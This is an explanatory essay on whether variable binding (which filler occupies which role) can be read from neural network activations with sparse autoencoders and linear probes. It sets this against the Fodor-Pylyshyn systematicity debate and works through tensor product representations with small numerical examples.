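# Can variable binding in neural activations be read off with sparse linear features?

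## What are variable binding and sparse linear features?

Variable binding is the link between a role and the filler that occupies it in a given case. A role is a position in a structure, such as the subject of a sentence, and a filler is the content in that position. In "cats chase dogs", *cats* fills the subject role and *dogs* the object role. "Dogs chase cats" has the same words and roles but swaps the fillers, which changes the meaning. Any system that handles both sentences correctly, including a neural network, must represent which filler goes with which role. A neural network holds its working information as lists of numbers, with no obvious place to store "subject = cats".

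Sparse linear features are a common way of reading those lists. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain how trained networks work inside, often describe a network's internal state as a sum of a few fixed directions, each of which stands for a concept and is active on few inputs. They have found such directions for many concepts. One well-known direction stood for the Golden Gate Bridge, and turning it up made a language model keep mentioning the bridge. It is much less clear whether the same approach can find bindings, and a toy example shows the difficulty.

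Suppose a network stores *cats* as the vector (1, 3), *chase* as (2, 0) and *dogs* as (4, 1), and stores a sentence by adding up its words. "Cats chase dogs" becomes (1, 3) + (2, 0) + (4, 1) = (7, 4). "Dogs chase cats" also becomes (7, 4), because addition ignores order. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (McCoy, Soulos and colleagues, 2026) uses the same sentence to make this point. No decoder could recover who chases whom from (7, 4), because the vector doesn't contain that information.

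The same problem arises in code and logic as in grammar. In `concatenate(x, y)`, the variable x fills the role of first argument, and swapping it with y changes the output. In "if P, then Q", P fills the role of antecedent, and "if Q, then P" is a different claim. Cognitive scientists call this the binding problem and have proposed several encodings that solve it, including one that multiplies each filler's vector by a vector for its role. Fodor and Pylyshyn argued in 1988 that neural networks face an in-principle limit in solving it.

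### Where the vectors are

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model is a stack of layers, and each layer computes one vector, called an activation, for each token position. An activation is usually thousands of numbers long.

Nearly all current language models are transformers, in which each layer adds to the vector it receives instead of overwriting it. The running total at a position is called the residual stream. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from other positions, and an MLP part, which works on one position at a time. As Shone and Dunlap (2026) describe in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, a single MLP neuron adds one fixed vector to the residual stream, multiplied by how strongly the neuron is firing. The architecture therefore produces sums of directions, which is a fair reason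 to look for them.

Because of its architecture, a transformer also faces a less crude form of the binding problem than the one above. It has separate activations for *cats*, *chase* and *dogs*, as well as information about word order, but it must still combine this information. If the text continues "The animals that run away are the", the activation at the last word has to lead to *dogs*. The link between role and filler may be inside one activation or in a relation between activations at two positions, from which attention can compute the answer when needed.

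### The linear representation hypothesis

The claim that networks encode information as sums of directions goes by the name of the linear representation hypothesis. Wattenberg and Viégas (2024), in *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*, write it as

x = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₘvₘ = Σ aᵢvᵢ

Here x is an activation with n numbers, each vᵢ is a unit vector that stands for one feature, and the coefficient aᵢ is that feature's strength in x. For most inputs, nearly all the coefficients are zero.

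Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025) found evidence for additivity in *From superposition to sparse codes*. They added a vision network's activations for a picture of an elephant and a picture of a pink ball, then compared the sum with the activation for a picture of both. Across ten such examples, the sum matched the activation for the combined picture better than a baseline did (p < 0.00001). The same test on the raw pixels showed no such effect (p ≈ 0.88).

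Klindt and colleagues treat "pink elephant" as *pink* plus *elephant*, and "pink ball" as *pink* plus *ball*. If both equations held exactly, an elephant beside a pink ball would have the same activation as a pink elephant beside a plain ball. Both would be *pink* + *elephant* + *ball*, which doesn't specify which object is pink. The measured matches are only approximate, so the part of the activation that the sum leaves out may well encode this information. A good fit to a sum of concepts is therefore weak evidence about binding.

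### Superposition, and why sparsity matters

A network can store more features (m) than it has dimensions (n) by using directions that are only nearly perpendicular. This is called superposition. Although n equations cannot in general determine more than n unknowns, the features can still be recovered if they are sparse enough, meaning that only a few are active at once.

To read feature j, take the inner product of the activation with that feature's direction (multiply the two vectors entry by entry and add up the results):

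⟨x, vⱼ⟩ = aⱼ + Σ aᵢ⟨vᵢ, vⱼ⟩, summed over every i other than j

The first term is the coefficient we want. The rest is interference from other active features. If an activation has 4,096 numbers and the feature directions are random, two directions typically have an inner product of about 1/√4096, or 1/64. With 49 other features active at strength 1, the interference is typically about √49/64, or 0.11, so a feature that is on is easy to tell from one that is off. With 16,384 others active, the interference is typically about 128/64, or 2, which is twice the signal.

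An even smaller case has three directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart. If only the first is active, with strength 1, the activation's inner products with the three directions are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and replacing the negative numbers with zero gives the correct strengths. If all three are active at equal strength, they cancel and the activation is the zero vector.

Compressed sensing, a branch of signal processing, makes this precise. Its theorems give conditions under which a long list of mostly zero coefficients can be recovered from a much shorter list of measurements. Klindt and colleagues use these theorems to explain why sparse coding methods can recover features from superposition. The features must be sparse and their directions must not overlap too much, but nobody can check either condition directly in a language model because the true features, if they exist, are unknown.

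### How a sparse autoencoder works

We already knew the directions in the calculation above, but a sparse autoencoder (SAE) has to learn them. An SAE is a second, smaller network that researchers train on a large collection of activations from the network they want to study. It processes each activation x as follows.

1. The encoder computes a score for each entry in a large dictionary, which usually has many more entries than x has numbers. The score is an inner product plus a constant, eᵢ · x + cᵢ.
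2. A nonlinearity turns most scores into zeros. In the simplest version it replaces negative scores with zero, so that zᵢ = max(0, eᵢ · x + cᵢ). Each zᵢ is the strength of one latent.
3. The decoder multiplies each active latent by a direction dᵢ of its own and adds the results to a constant vector b. The total, x̂ = b + Σ zᵢdᵢ, is the SAE's attempt to rebuild x.
4. Training adjusts all these numbers to make a loss small. A common choice is ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ|zᵢ|, where the first term punishes bad reconstruction and the second punishes the use of many latents. The constant λ sets the exchange rate between them.

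The penalty in step 4 enforces sparsity, but it also shrinks the strengths of the latents that remain (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026, *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies). TopK SAEs avoid this by dropping the penalty and keeping only the K largest scores for each input. BatchTopK shares a budget of latents across a batch of inputs, so a complicated activation can have more latents than a simple one. JumpReLU learns a threshold for each latent.

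After training, a person or a language model looks at the inputs that activate a latent and proposes a label for it. The training loss rewards accurate reconstruction with few active latents and doesn't refer to concepts. Researchers hope that the dictionary that best meets this objective will also be meaningful.

That hope can fail even when the true features are known. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe an experiment on data generated from 128 known features, in which a TopK SAE recovered 98.4% of them with K set to 20, but 23.4% with K set to 50. Their survey also describes two failures that matter when interpreting latents. In splitting, a concept is spread over several latents. In absorption, a specialised latent activates in place of a broader one. For example, a latent for poodles might also carry the information "dog", so that the dog latent doesn't activate on poodles. In both cases,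 an inactive latent does not show that the information is missing.

### Probes and patching

A linear probe is a simpler tool. To find out whether an activation records that *cats* is the subject, a researcher collects activations from many sentences, labels each one by whether *cats* is the subject, and trains a linear classifier on them. The classifier consists of a direction w and a constant c, chosen so that w · x + c is positive when *cats* is the subject and negative when it isn't, where x is the activation. If the probe does well on new sentences, a weighted sum of the activation's numbers is enough to read off the property.

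The main attraction of SAEs is that, unlike probes, they do not need labels. Someone has to choose a property to look for before training a probe, whereas an SAE might turn up a feature that nobody thought to look for. However, an SAE's limited dictionary has to cover everything that helps to reconstruct activations, so it may have no feature that cleanly represents a particular property.

Neither tool shows whether the network uses the information. Researchers test this with activation patching. They run the network on "Dogs chase cats. The animals that run away are the" and save an activation at some layer and position. Then they run it on the version that begins "Cats chase dogs", replace the activation computed there with the saved one, and let the run continue. If the answer changes from *dogs* to *cats*, the patched activation carried something that determines the answer. Near the top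 of the network, that may be just the finished answer, with no record of roles, so the choice of layer and position matters a lot.

Researchers can also patch along a single direction, or change one latent and leave the others alone. These interventions can mislead in two ways. First, replacing x with an edited reconstruction also discards whatever the SAE failed to reconstruct, so a careful experiment keeps the error and adds only the change in the decoded latents. Second, and more seriously, patching can change the answer by a route that the network did not use before the intervention. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a case, due to Makelov and colleagues, in which the patched direction mixed a component that tracked the concept but had no connection to the output with a component that could drive the output but was normally inactive. Patching moved the signal from the first component to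 the second, which changed the answer.

### Sparse autoencoders in 2026

Researchers still use SAEs in 2026, but SAEs have a weaker reputation than they did two years earlier. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) got similar results from simple methods without SAEs on several tasks where SAEs had first looked promising. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind found that SAEs did worse than linear probes at detecting harmful intent in users' prompts when those prompts were of a different kind from the training data, and the team made fundamental SAE research a lower priority.

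Researchers at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, still use SAEs to investigate worrying behaviour. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) calls SAEs "a valuable tool" for this and gives as examples latents for distress and for awareness of being under evaluation. It also criticises SAEs for reading one token position at a time, which means that even a short transcript yields thousands to millions of latent activations, many of them about syntax or particular words. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) says that the main aim of Anthropic's interpretability team used to be to decompose networks fully into interpretable parts, but that over the past year the team has turned to work with more immediate safety benefits.

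Some researchers now doubt that a learned dictionary is necessary. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that a network's own MLP neurons are as sparse a set of features as SAE latents. Cammarata goes further in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, arguing that the field misread its classic evidence for superposition. This dispute matters less for binding than it might seem, because a neuron, like a latent, adds a multiple of one fixed direction, and a list of active neurons also leaves open which features belong together.

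### A binding that no latent shows

In principle, the network could distinguish the two roles by having one direction for cats-as-subject and another for cats-as-object. Each direction would be a pair feature, which an SAE could in principle find like any other feature. McCoy and colleagues think language models are unlikely to work this way, because they would have to learn an independent direction for every word in every position.

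But a network can record who chases whom without any pair features. Suppose it uses the same vectors, (1, 3), (2, 0) and (4, 1), but doubles the object's vector. "Cats chase dogs" is now (1, 3) + (2, 0) + (8, 2) = (11, 5), while "dogs chase cats" is (4, 1) + (2, 0) + (2, 6) = (8, 7). A linear probe can distinguish the two sentences because the first number minus the second is 6 in one case and 1 in the other. Later layers could use the same difference. Yet an SAE with one latent each for *cats*, *chase* and *dogs* would have the same three latents active for both sentences, differing only in strength. No latent would stand for "subject", so a reader who relied on the labels would miss the binding.

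Real networks may not use this code, and it would work poorly for longer sentences. But it shows that a binding can be present in a network's activations, decodable by a linear probe, and shown by patching to be something the network relies on, yet still not appear as a few clean latents. How often that happens depends on which code networks use for binding and how an SAE decomposes that code.

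## What did Fodor and Pylyshyn say neural networks lack?

In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn argued that thought requires representations whose parts can recur in different positions, and that neural networks lack them. They were criticising connectionism, the attempt to explain the mind with networks of simple connected units instead of rules that operate on symbols. The networks they had in mind were much smaller than today's language models, but several of their points apply equally well to a list of active SAE latents.

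Fodor and Pylyshyn compare two machines that infer A from "A and B". One writes symbols on a tape, and whenever a string of the form P&Q appears, it writes P. The string "A&B" contains "A" as a physical part. The rule depends only on the form of the string, so it also handles (A∨B∨C)&(D∨E∨F). The other machine is a network in which a node labelled "A&B" excites a node labelled "A". The network draws the same inference, but no part of the "A&B" node means A. Only the label contains an "A", and changing the labels would not affect how the network runs.

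The same is true of SAE labels. A latent labelled "cats as subject" adds a single direction, and its two-part label is no evidence that the direction has a *cats* part and a *subject* part.

Fodor and Pylyshyn call a system classical if it meets two conditions. Its complex representations must have constituents, and the meaning of the whole must depend on what the constituents mean and how they fit together. Its processes must also respond to that structure. They mean both conditions literally, so the constituents must correspond to something physical that causes the system's behaviour.

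### The argument from systematicity

The argument has four steps.

1. Thought is systematic. Anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John.
2. The explanation is that the two thoughts have the same parts in different positions, and that mental processes respond to the arrangement.
3. The nodes of a network only excite or inhibit one another. No node is part of another, so a network has no parts of the kind that this explanation needs.
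4. Engineers could still build a network that runs a symbol system, but then the symbols would explain the systematicity and the network would only be the hardware.

In *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity*, Fodor and McLaughlin (1991; first published 1990) state the conclusion as a dilemma. If a network can't account for systematicity, it is an inadequate basis for a theory of thought, and if it accounts for systematicity through constituents, it merely implements a classical theory.

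In support of step 1, Fodor and Pylyshyn point out that someone who learned English from an enormous phrase book might know how to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat, but not that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat. Native speakers never have gaps like that. Fodor and Pylyshyn thought animals don't either. It would be strange, they said, if we could train an animal to choose the picture in which the square is larger than the triangle, but never the one in which the triangle is larger than the square. They offered this claim about animals as a bet and cited no experiments. In *Can Connectionist Models Exhibit Non-Classical Structure Sensitivity?*, Niklasson and van Gelder (1994) complain that Fodor and Pylyshyn left systematicity vague in 1988 and that nobody had explored its limits in people. With a trained network, we can test which combinations it handles instead of relying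 on intuition.

Step 2 also requires the parts to mean roughly the same thing wherever they occur. If *cats* meant something different as an object, understanding "cats chase dogs" would be little help in understanding "dogs chase cats". An SAE latent for *cats* that is active in both sentences seems a good candidate for such a part, but it doesn't indicate whether *cats* is the subject or the object.

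### Pair features in 1988

Fodor and Pylyshyn considered pair features, which combine a word with its grammatical position. Some connectionists had proposed to represent "John loves Mary" as the set {John-subject, loves, Mary-object}. This distinguishes the sentence from "Mary loves John", but such sets can't always distinguish sentences with two clauses. "Cats chase dogs and mice fear owls" gives the set {cats-subject, chase, dogs-object, mice-subject, fear, owls-object}, and so does "Mice chase dogs and cats fear owls".

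One could add features for bigger chunks, such as cats-chasing-dogs, but with 10,000 nouns and 1,000 verbs, simple clauses alone would need 10,000 × 1,000 × 10,000, or a hundred billion, features. Even these wouldn't distinguish "cats chase dogs because mice fear owls" from "mice fear owls because cats chase dogs".

These two problems are less serious for a transformer than for the networks of 1988. A transformer has an activation at every token, so it can keep the two clauses in different places. And 10,000 nouns in two roles need only 20,000 pair features. A third objection is harder to avoid. If *cats-subject* and *cats-object* are both primitive features, they are no more related to each other than either is to *has-a-handle*, so the code doesn't explain why a system that has one should have the other. A language model might still learn both because its training text contains cats in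 both roles, but then the explanation would be the text rather than the code.

### Did the argument prove too much?

Everyone in the debate, including Fodor and Pylyshyn, accepted that a network can implement a Turing machine, an idealised general-purpose computer, and that a Turing machine can process structured symbols. But the philosopher David Chalmers (1993) points out in *Connectionism and compositionality* that Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument against networks makes no exception for such a network. If the argument were sound, even a network running a symbol system would have no structured representations, which is false.

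Chalmers locates the mistake in step 3. The argument extends a conclusion about networks in which each concept has its own node to distributed networks, in which a concept is a pattern over many units. Fodor and Pylyshyn were right that spreading a concept over many units doesn't by itself give it parts, but it doesn't rule out parts either. If a concept always has the same location, the network can only combine concepts by switching them all on together, so "John loves the girl" looks the same as "the girl loves John". A distributed network can represent the same concept with different patterns, depending on where the concept appears in the sentence.

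This refutes the claim that a network must implement a classical system to have the required structure, or at least leaves that claim unsupported. It doesn't show that any particular network has the structure. To show that, connectionists needed a code for representing the structure in a network's activations.

### Constituents that are recoverable but not present

In *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures*, Smolensky (1990) describes the tensor product representation (TPR), which multiplies each filler's vector by a vector for its role and adds the products. In *Tensor Products and Split-Level Architecture*, Guarini (1996) works through the example "Jack loves Jill". The network stores one vector for the whole sentence. Queried with the subject role, it returns the vector for Jack, and queried with Jack, it returns the role. The same operations build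 "Jill loves Jack" from the same fillers and roles, so a network that uses this code for all its fillers and roles can represent both sentences. Yet the vector for Jack doesn't appear inside the vector for the sentence.

Tim van Gelder (1989), in *Compositionality and the Explanation of Cognitive Processes*, distinguishes two ways to build a complex representation from parts. In concatenative compositionality, the whole contains its parts, as the written sentence "Jack loves Jill" contains the word "Jack". Functional compositionality requires only general and reliable procedures for building the whole from the parts and getting the parts back.

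The example is Gödel numbering, a way of coding logical formulas as whole numbers. If the negation sign has the number 3 and the proposition P has the number 5, the formula "not P" has the number 2³ × 3⁵ = 1944. To decode it, we divide by 2 until the result no longer divides evenly, which takes three divisions and leaves 243, or 3⁵. The exponents are 3 and 5, so the formula is "not P". Both constituents can be recovered from 1944, but neither 3 nor 5 appears among its digits.

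Fodor and the philosopher Brian McLaughlin did not accept recoverable constituents as a substitute. They stipulated that one expression is a classical constituent of another "only if the first is tokened whenever the second is tokened" (quoted in Aydede's *Language of Thought*). To token an expression is to produce an instance of it. Writing "Jack loves Jill" requires writing "Jack", but a network can hold the TPR for the sentence without holding the vector for Jack. Aydede takes the underlying worry to be that absent constituents can't cause anything, so the network's processes can't be sensitive to them.

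### Does decoding a constituent show that the network uses it?

This problem is familiar in interpretability, where a linear probe takes the place of Smolensky's unbinding procedure. When a probe outputs "*cats* is the subject", the researcher has computed that outside the network, and the network itself may never compute anything like it.

A probe can recover a binding that the network doesn't use. Suppose an activation has two numbers, p and q. The number q is 1 when *cats* is the subject and −1 when *dogs* is, and every later layer uses only p. A probe that reads q identifies the subject correctly every time, but changing q has no effect on the network's output.

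However, a constituent can be a cause without being separately present, and Fodor and McLaughlin would be wrong to conclude otherwise. Suppose an activation x is the sum of a subject part s and an object part o, and a neuron in the next layer computes the inner product w · x. Since w · x = w · s + w · o, the subject part contributes w · s to the neuron's input even though the network never separates it from o. If we replaced s with another vector s′, the input would change by w · (s′ − s).

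That makes causal influence possible, but other pieces that add up to the same vector can have it too. The vector (7, 4) from the earlier example is (1, 3) + (2, 0) + (4, 1), the sum for *cats*, *chase* and *dogs*. It is also (5, 5) + (2, −1), and those pieces contribute to w · x as well. Fodor and McLaughlin also object that a vector has no unique decomposition. Guarini replies that a string doesn't have one either, since "Jack loves Jill" also divides into "Ja", "cklov" and "esJill". The right division is the one that the system's own operations follow. This criterion works well for a TPR network, because its designer chose the fillers, roles and operations. Nobody chose a language model's encoding, so researchers have to find out which division its later layers use. An SAE is trained to find a division that reconstructs activations accurately with few latents, which may not be the one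 those layers use.

### Networks that use structure without unpacking it

If a network had to extract its constituents before it could use them, defenders of the classical view could reply that it just implemented their theory. Chalmers built a network to show that extraction isn't necessary. Its task was to turn active sentences such as "John loves Michael" into passive ones such as "Michael is loved by John". Each sentence had three slots with five possible words in each, so there were 125 sentences of each kind.

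The experiment used an encoder, of a type Jordan Pollack had devised, that learned to compress each sentence into 13 numbers and expand them back into the sentence. A second network then learned from 75 pairs of sentences to map the numbers for an active sentence to those for its passive version. For all 50 remaining active sentences, its output decoded to the correct passive. A network for the reverse task did equally well.

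This is good evidence against the claim that processing can respond to structure only if the constituents are separately present. The second network got new sentences right, so it hadn't simply memorised a table, and it had no step that unpacked the words. But the test was fairly easy. The encoder had already trained on all 250 sentences, including those in the test. The second network trained on 75 of the 125 active sentences, which almost certainly included every word in every position it could take. The result also doesn't show what the second network's 13 hidden units compute, or which aspects of the code make John the subject.

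Niklasson and van Gelder set a harder test, in which a network learned to convert formulas of the form "A implies B" into "not A, or B", and back again. Four proposition symbols, p, q, r and s, gave 288 such inferences. The network trained on the 126 that didn't contain s, then correctly handled all 162 that did, in each of five runs from different random starting weights. However, a separate network produced the vector for s from the information that s was a proposition, which made s resemble the familiar symbols. This seems reasonable, since a person can't use a new word properly without knowing whether it is a noun or a verb. But the network therefore generalised to a new member of a known category, not to something wholly unfamiliar.

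Fodor and McLaughlin made another reply to such demonstrations, and both Chalmers and Guarini quote it. They argued that systematicity is a law of thought, so a theory should explain why it has to hold, not just show that a network can be systematic. In their example, Smolensky could wire a network to represent aRb if and only if it represents bRa, but he could equally well wire one to represent aRb if and only if it represents *The Last of the Mohicans*.

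Chalmers answers that a differently wired brain might not be systematic either, yet nobody concludes that human systematicity is an accident. He argues that the test is whether normal development reliably produces a systematic system, but concedes that connectionists had no account of development yet. Guarini adds that a TPR architecture, unlike neural networks in general, does guarantee systematicity. Language models lack that guarantee because nothing in a transformer forces it to use a TPR. But their development is a training run, which researchers can repeat and examine the results of.

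The participants never agreed on who was right. Fodor (1997), in *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity (Continued)*, still rejected Smolensky's solution. Lormand's *Connectionist Languages of Thought* agrees that the 1988 argument fails, but holds that its conclusion survives the alleged counterexamples. Aydede argues that much of the dispute rests on a mistake, because whether constituents are explicitly present is a detail of implementation. On this view, a network that met both of the classical conditions without explicit constituents would still have a language of thought. This seems right to me only as a point about definitions. It doesn't solve the practical problem of showing that a given network meets the second condition, which is that its processes respond to the structure.

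### Four tests for reading off a binding

Suppose a researcher claims to have read "*cats* is the subject" off an activation. The debate suggests four tests of that claim.

1. Decoding: some procedure recovers from the activation which filler has which role.
2. Isolation: a few named components, such as latents or neurons, carry the binding, so that anyone can see it from which of them are active.
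3. Held-out combinations: the reading works for combinations of role and filler that were absent from the data used to fit it.
4. Intervention: changing what the researcher read changes the network's behaviour in the way the reading predicts.

Smolensky's and van Gelder's codes meet the decoding standard. Successful decoding shows that the information is present, but only relative to a particular decoder. Factorising recovers the formula from 1944, whereas a linear probe on the number would fail because neighbouring numbers have unrelated factors (1945 is 5 × 389). A very powerful decoder, given the activations of every word in order, could itself learn to parse the sentence, and its success would show only that the network had kept the words and their order. Reports of successful decoding should therefore specify the decoder. As the example with p and q showed, even a perfect linear probe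 doesn't establish that the network uses the information the probe recovers.

The isolation test had little role in the 1988 debate, because classical symbols are already separate. It matters here because SAEs are meant to reveal bindings that nobody has labelled. Separate latents for *cats*, *chase* and *dogs* don't pass, as the earlier example showed. A latent for *cats* as subject would pass if it were active in sentences where *cats* is the subject and inactive in others. Passing wouldn't show that the code is systematic, because the latent might have no relation to the one for *cats* as object. If a set of components fails, the network may still have binding that those components don't display.

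The test on held-out combinations comes from systematicity. In the earlier code that doubles the object's vector, with *cats* = (1, 3), *chase* = (2, 0) and *dogs* = (4, 1), "cats chase dogs" is (11, 5) and "dogs chase cats" is (8, 7). A probe that labels *cats* the subject whenever the first number minus the second is above 3.5 gets both sentences right. But if we add *owls* = (0, 1), "cats chase owls" is (1, 3) + (2, 0) + (0, 2) = (3, 5). The difference is −2, so the probe wrongly labels *cats* as not the subject.

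Three animals give six sentences in which one chases another, and no linear probe can classify all six correctly. The vectors for "cats chase dogs" and "cats chase owls" add up to (14, 10). So do the vectors for "owls chase cats", (4, 7), and "owls chase dogs", (10, 3). A linear probe's scores for the two pairs must therefore have the same total, so it can't score both sentences in the first pair positive and both in the second negative. Yet the code is perfectly systematic. A decoder with the word vectors and the doubling rule could compute the sum for each of the six sentences and pick the one that matches.

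Passing this test is evidence that roles and fillers make the same contribution in different combinations, which is what Fodor and Pylyshyn required of constituents. A dictionary of unrelated pair features would fail, because the direction for *cats* as object can't be inferred from examples of *cats* as subject. The strength of the evidence depends on what the researcher held out. Niklasson and van Gelder distinguish new sentences whose words are all in familiar positions, sentences with a word in a new position, and sentences with an entirely new word. A strict test for *cats* would hold out every sentence in which it is the object. Even then, the language model will have been trained on many such sentences, so the test shows whether the reading generalises, but not how the model would handle a combination missing from its training data.

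Intervening on activations meets Fodor and McLaughlin's demand for causes, provided that the prediction is specific. If a researcher changes the subject from *cats* to *dogs* in the activation for "cats chase owls", the model's answer to "who is chasing?" should change to *dogs*, and its answer to "who is running away?" should stay *owls*. Replacing the whole activation with one from "dogs chase owls" is much weaker evidence, because it changes everything else stored there too. If both answers come out as predicted, the edited part can control the behaviour, but the model may not normally rely on it, since an edit can work through a previously inactive pathway, as in the case from Makelov and colleagues. A failure is also ambiguous, because the model may keep a second copy of the binding at another position.

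The same part of the activation has to pass all four tests. If a probe decodes the subject along one direction and a patch along another direction changes the answer, there is still no evidence that the model uses what the probe decodes. The evidence from Chalmers's network is also incomplete. Its codes passed the decoding test and it handled new sentences, but Chalmers did not isolate the part of the 13 numbers that made John the subject, or change that part and check whether John's role changed.

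## How can a vector store which filler has which role?

Nobody knows which part of Chalmers's 13 numbers encodes John as the subject. In Smolensky's tensor product representation (TPR), we know how the subject is encoded because the design gives every role its own vector.

A TPR binds a filler f to a role r by taking their outer product f ⊗ r, a table with one row for each number in f and one column for each number in r. The entry in row i and column j is fᵢ × rⱼ. A structure with several pairs becomes the sum of their tables:

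T = f₁ ⊗ r₁ + f₂ ⊗ r₂ + …

Take new vectors for the animals, *cats* = (2, 1) and *dogs* = (1, 3), and let the subject role be (1, 0) and the object role (1, 1). Leaving out the verb for now, and writing each table row by row, "cats chase dogs" is

*cats* ⊗ subject + *dogs* ⊗ object = [[2, 0], [1, 0]] + [[1, 1], [3, 3]] = [[3, 1], [4, 3]]

Swapping the nouns gives [[1, 0], [3, 0]] + [[2, 2], [1, 1]] = [[3, 2], [4, 1]]. The two sentences now have different codes, even though each code is still only a sum.

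Reading a filler back out, or unbinding, needs another vector for each role. The unbinding vector uⱼ must satisfy rᵢ · uⱼ = 1 when i = j and rᵢ · uⱼ = 0 otherwise. Multiplying the table by uⱼ then removes every filler except the one in role j:

T uⱼ = Σ fᵢ (rᵢ · uⱼ) = fⱼ

For these two roles the unbinding vectors are (1, −1) for the subject and (0, 1) for the object. Multiplying [[3, 1], [4, 3]] by (1, −1) gives (3 − 1, 4 − 3) = (2, 1), which is *cats*. Multiplying it by (0, 1) gives (1, 3), which is *dogs*. Multiplying the swapped sentence's matrix by (1, −1) gives (3 − 2, 4 − 1) = (1, 3), so its subject is *dogs*.

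A network would hold the table as a plain list, (3, 1, 4, 3). Unbinding computes each number in the answer as a weighted sum of the numbers in that list, so a linear probe can do it. Addition can also change one binding and leave the other alone, as the intervention test requires. For example, adding (*dogs* − *cats*) ⊗ subject = [[−1, 0], [2, 0]] to the first sentence's table gives [[2, 1], [6, 3]], which unbinds to *dogs* as subject and still to *dogs* as object.

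### Earlier codes as special cases

Plain addition of word vectors is a TPR in which every role has the same one-number vector, (1). The code that doubled the object's vector is a TPR with (1) for the subject and (2) for the object. That subject role has no unbinding vector, because the vector would have to be a single number u with 1 × u = 1 and 2 × u = 0. This is why no linear probe could pick out the subject in all six sentences about cats, dogs and owls.

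With the two-number roles, a linear probe can detect whether *cats* is the subject. The top left entry of the table minus the top right entry is the first number of the subject's vector, whatever the object is. If *owls* is (0, 1), that number is 2 for *cats*, 1 for *dogs* and 0 for *owls*, so a threshold of 1.5 separates *cats* from the other two.

Roles such as (1, 0) and (0, 1) put each filler in a separate block of numbers. If each filler vector also has a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, the table has one number for each filler-role pair, which is the pair-feature code. Smolensky, in *Analysis of distributed representation of constituent structure in connectionist systems*, lists the drawbacks of this code: most units are idle at any time, the number of positions has a rigid limit, and similar sequences don't get similar codes. More generally, both fillers and roles can be patterns over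 many units, so what a network learns about one role can carry over to a similar role.

The designer also has to choose the roles, and some choices lose information before any vectors are assigned. Smolensky discusses a scheme that describes each letter of a string by its neighbours, so a role might be "between w and d". This suits English past tenses, where the ending depends on the sound before it. But it gives the strings "aaa" and "aaaa" the same set of filler-role pairs, so they get the same vector under any multiplication rule.

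### When unbinding is exact

Smolensky proves that unbinding is exact if each role has one filler and the role vectors in use are linearly independent, meaning that none of them is a weighted sum of the others. They don't have to be perpendicular. For example, (1, 0) and (1, 1) are independent but not perpendicular. Zhang and McCoy (2026) point out in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* that role vectors are very likely to be independent if there are no more roles than numbers in each role vector.

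Adding the verb to the example breaks the condition. Let the verb role be (0, 1) and *chase* be (1, 2). The object role (1, 1) is then the sum of the subject and verb roles, so any u that gives 1 with the subject role and 0 with the object role must give −1 with the verb role. The table for the whole sentence is [[3, 2], [4, 5]], and unbinding the subject gives (1, −1), which is *cats* minus *chase*. Role vectors with three numbers would fix this.

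Role vectors can also be only barely independent. If they were (1, 0) and (1, 0.1), the unbinding vector for the subject would be (1, −10), and an error of 0.1 in a stored number could become an error of 1 in the answer. Zhang and McCoy have to estimate role vectors from trained networks, which introduces such errors. They therefore use a regularised inverse, which avoids very large unbinding vectors but loses some accuracy.

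There is a cruder method that works with any number of roles, which is to multiply the table by the role vector itself. The result contains every filler, and the weight of the wrong filler fⱼ relative to the right one fᵢ is

(rⱼ · rᵢ) / (rᵢ · rᵢ)

Smolensky calls this the intrusion of role j into role i. It is zero for perpendicular roles. In the example it is 1, so multiplying the table by the subject role (1, 0) gives (3, 4), which is *cats* plus *dogs*, for both sentences. The table contains the binding, but this multiplication doesn't recover it.

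Long random role vectors are nearly perpendicular, so they produce much less intrusion. For random unit vectors with N numbers, Smolensky derives an average absolute intrusion of √(2/(π(N − 1))), which is about 0.035 when N = 512. At that length, the sizes of the intrusions add up to the size of the right filler once the structure has about 29 pairs. This number of pairs grows with the square root of N.

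That estimate is very conservative, as Smolensky says, because real errors can be positive or negative and partly cancel. If the fillers have equal length and are unrelated to each other, the total error for n pairs is about √((n − 1)/N) times the length of the right filler, and reaches that length when n is around 513. Exact unbinding would have no error up to 512 roles but isn't available beyond that. The crude method has some error from the second pair onwards but no sharp limit on the number of pairs.

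Even exact unbinding doesn't make every question about a structure linear. Smolensky considers the four strings ax, bx, ay and by, whose codes always satisfy ax + by = bx + ay. The animals give the same equation:

"cats chase cats" + "dogs chase dogs" = "cats chase dogs" + "dogs chase cats"

Both sides equal [[6, 3], [8, 4]], so by the same argument as for the doubling code, a linear probe can't score the first two sentences positive and the last two negative. It can be used to identify who is chasing and who is running away, but determining whether they are the same kind of animal takes a nonlinear step after the unbinding.

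### Structures inside structures

In "Owls know that cats chase dogs", *cats* is the subject of a clause that is the object of *know*. Its role therefore has two parts, and the binding becomes *cats* ⊗ subject ⊗ object. This is a three-way table with an entry for every combination of one number from each vector. Each further level of clause embedding adds another factor.

If fillers have 512 numbers and roles have 8, one level takes 512 × 8 = 4,096 numbers, two levels take 32,768 and three take 262,144. The first level alone would fill an activation of the size used in the superposition example. Terms from different levels also can't be added directly, because *owls* ⊗ subject is a two-dimensional array and *cats* ⊗ subject ⊗ object is a three-dimensional one.

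Smolensky avoids the second difficulty by giving each position in a tree its own role vector. In a binary tree, a position is a path such as "left, right, right". Taking the left branch is then a linear operation that removes the first "left" from every path starting that way and sends all other roles to zero. A network could use this operation to extract a whole clause without identifying its words. This is another way to process structure without unpacking it, and here we can show mathematically why it works. The drawback is that exact unbinding needs an independent role vector for each position, and a tree ten levels deep has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 positions at the bottom.

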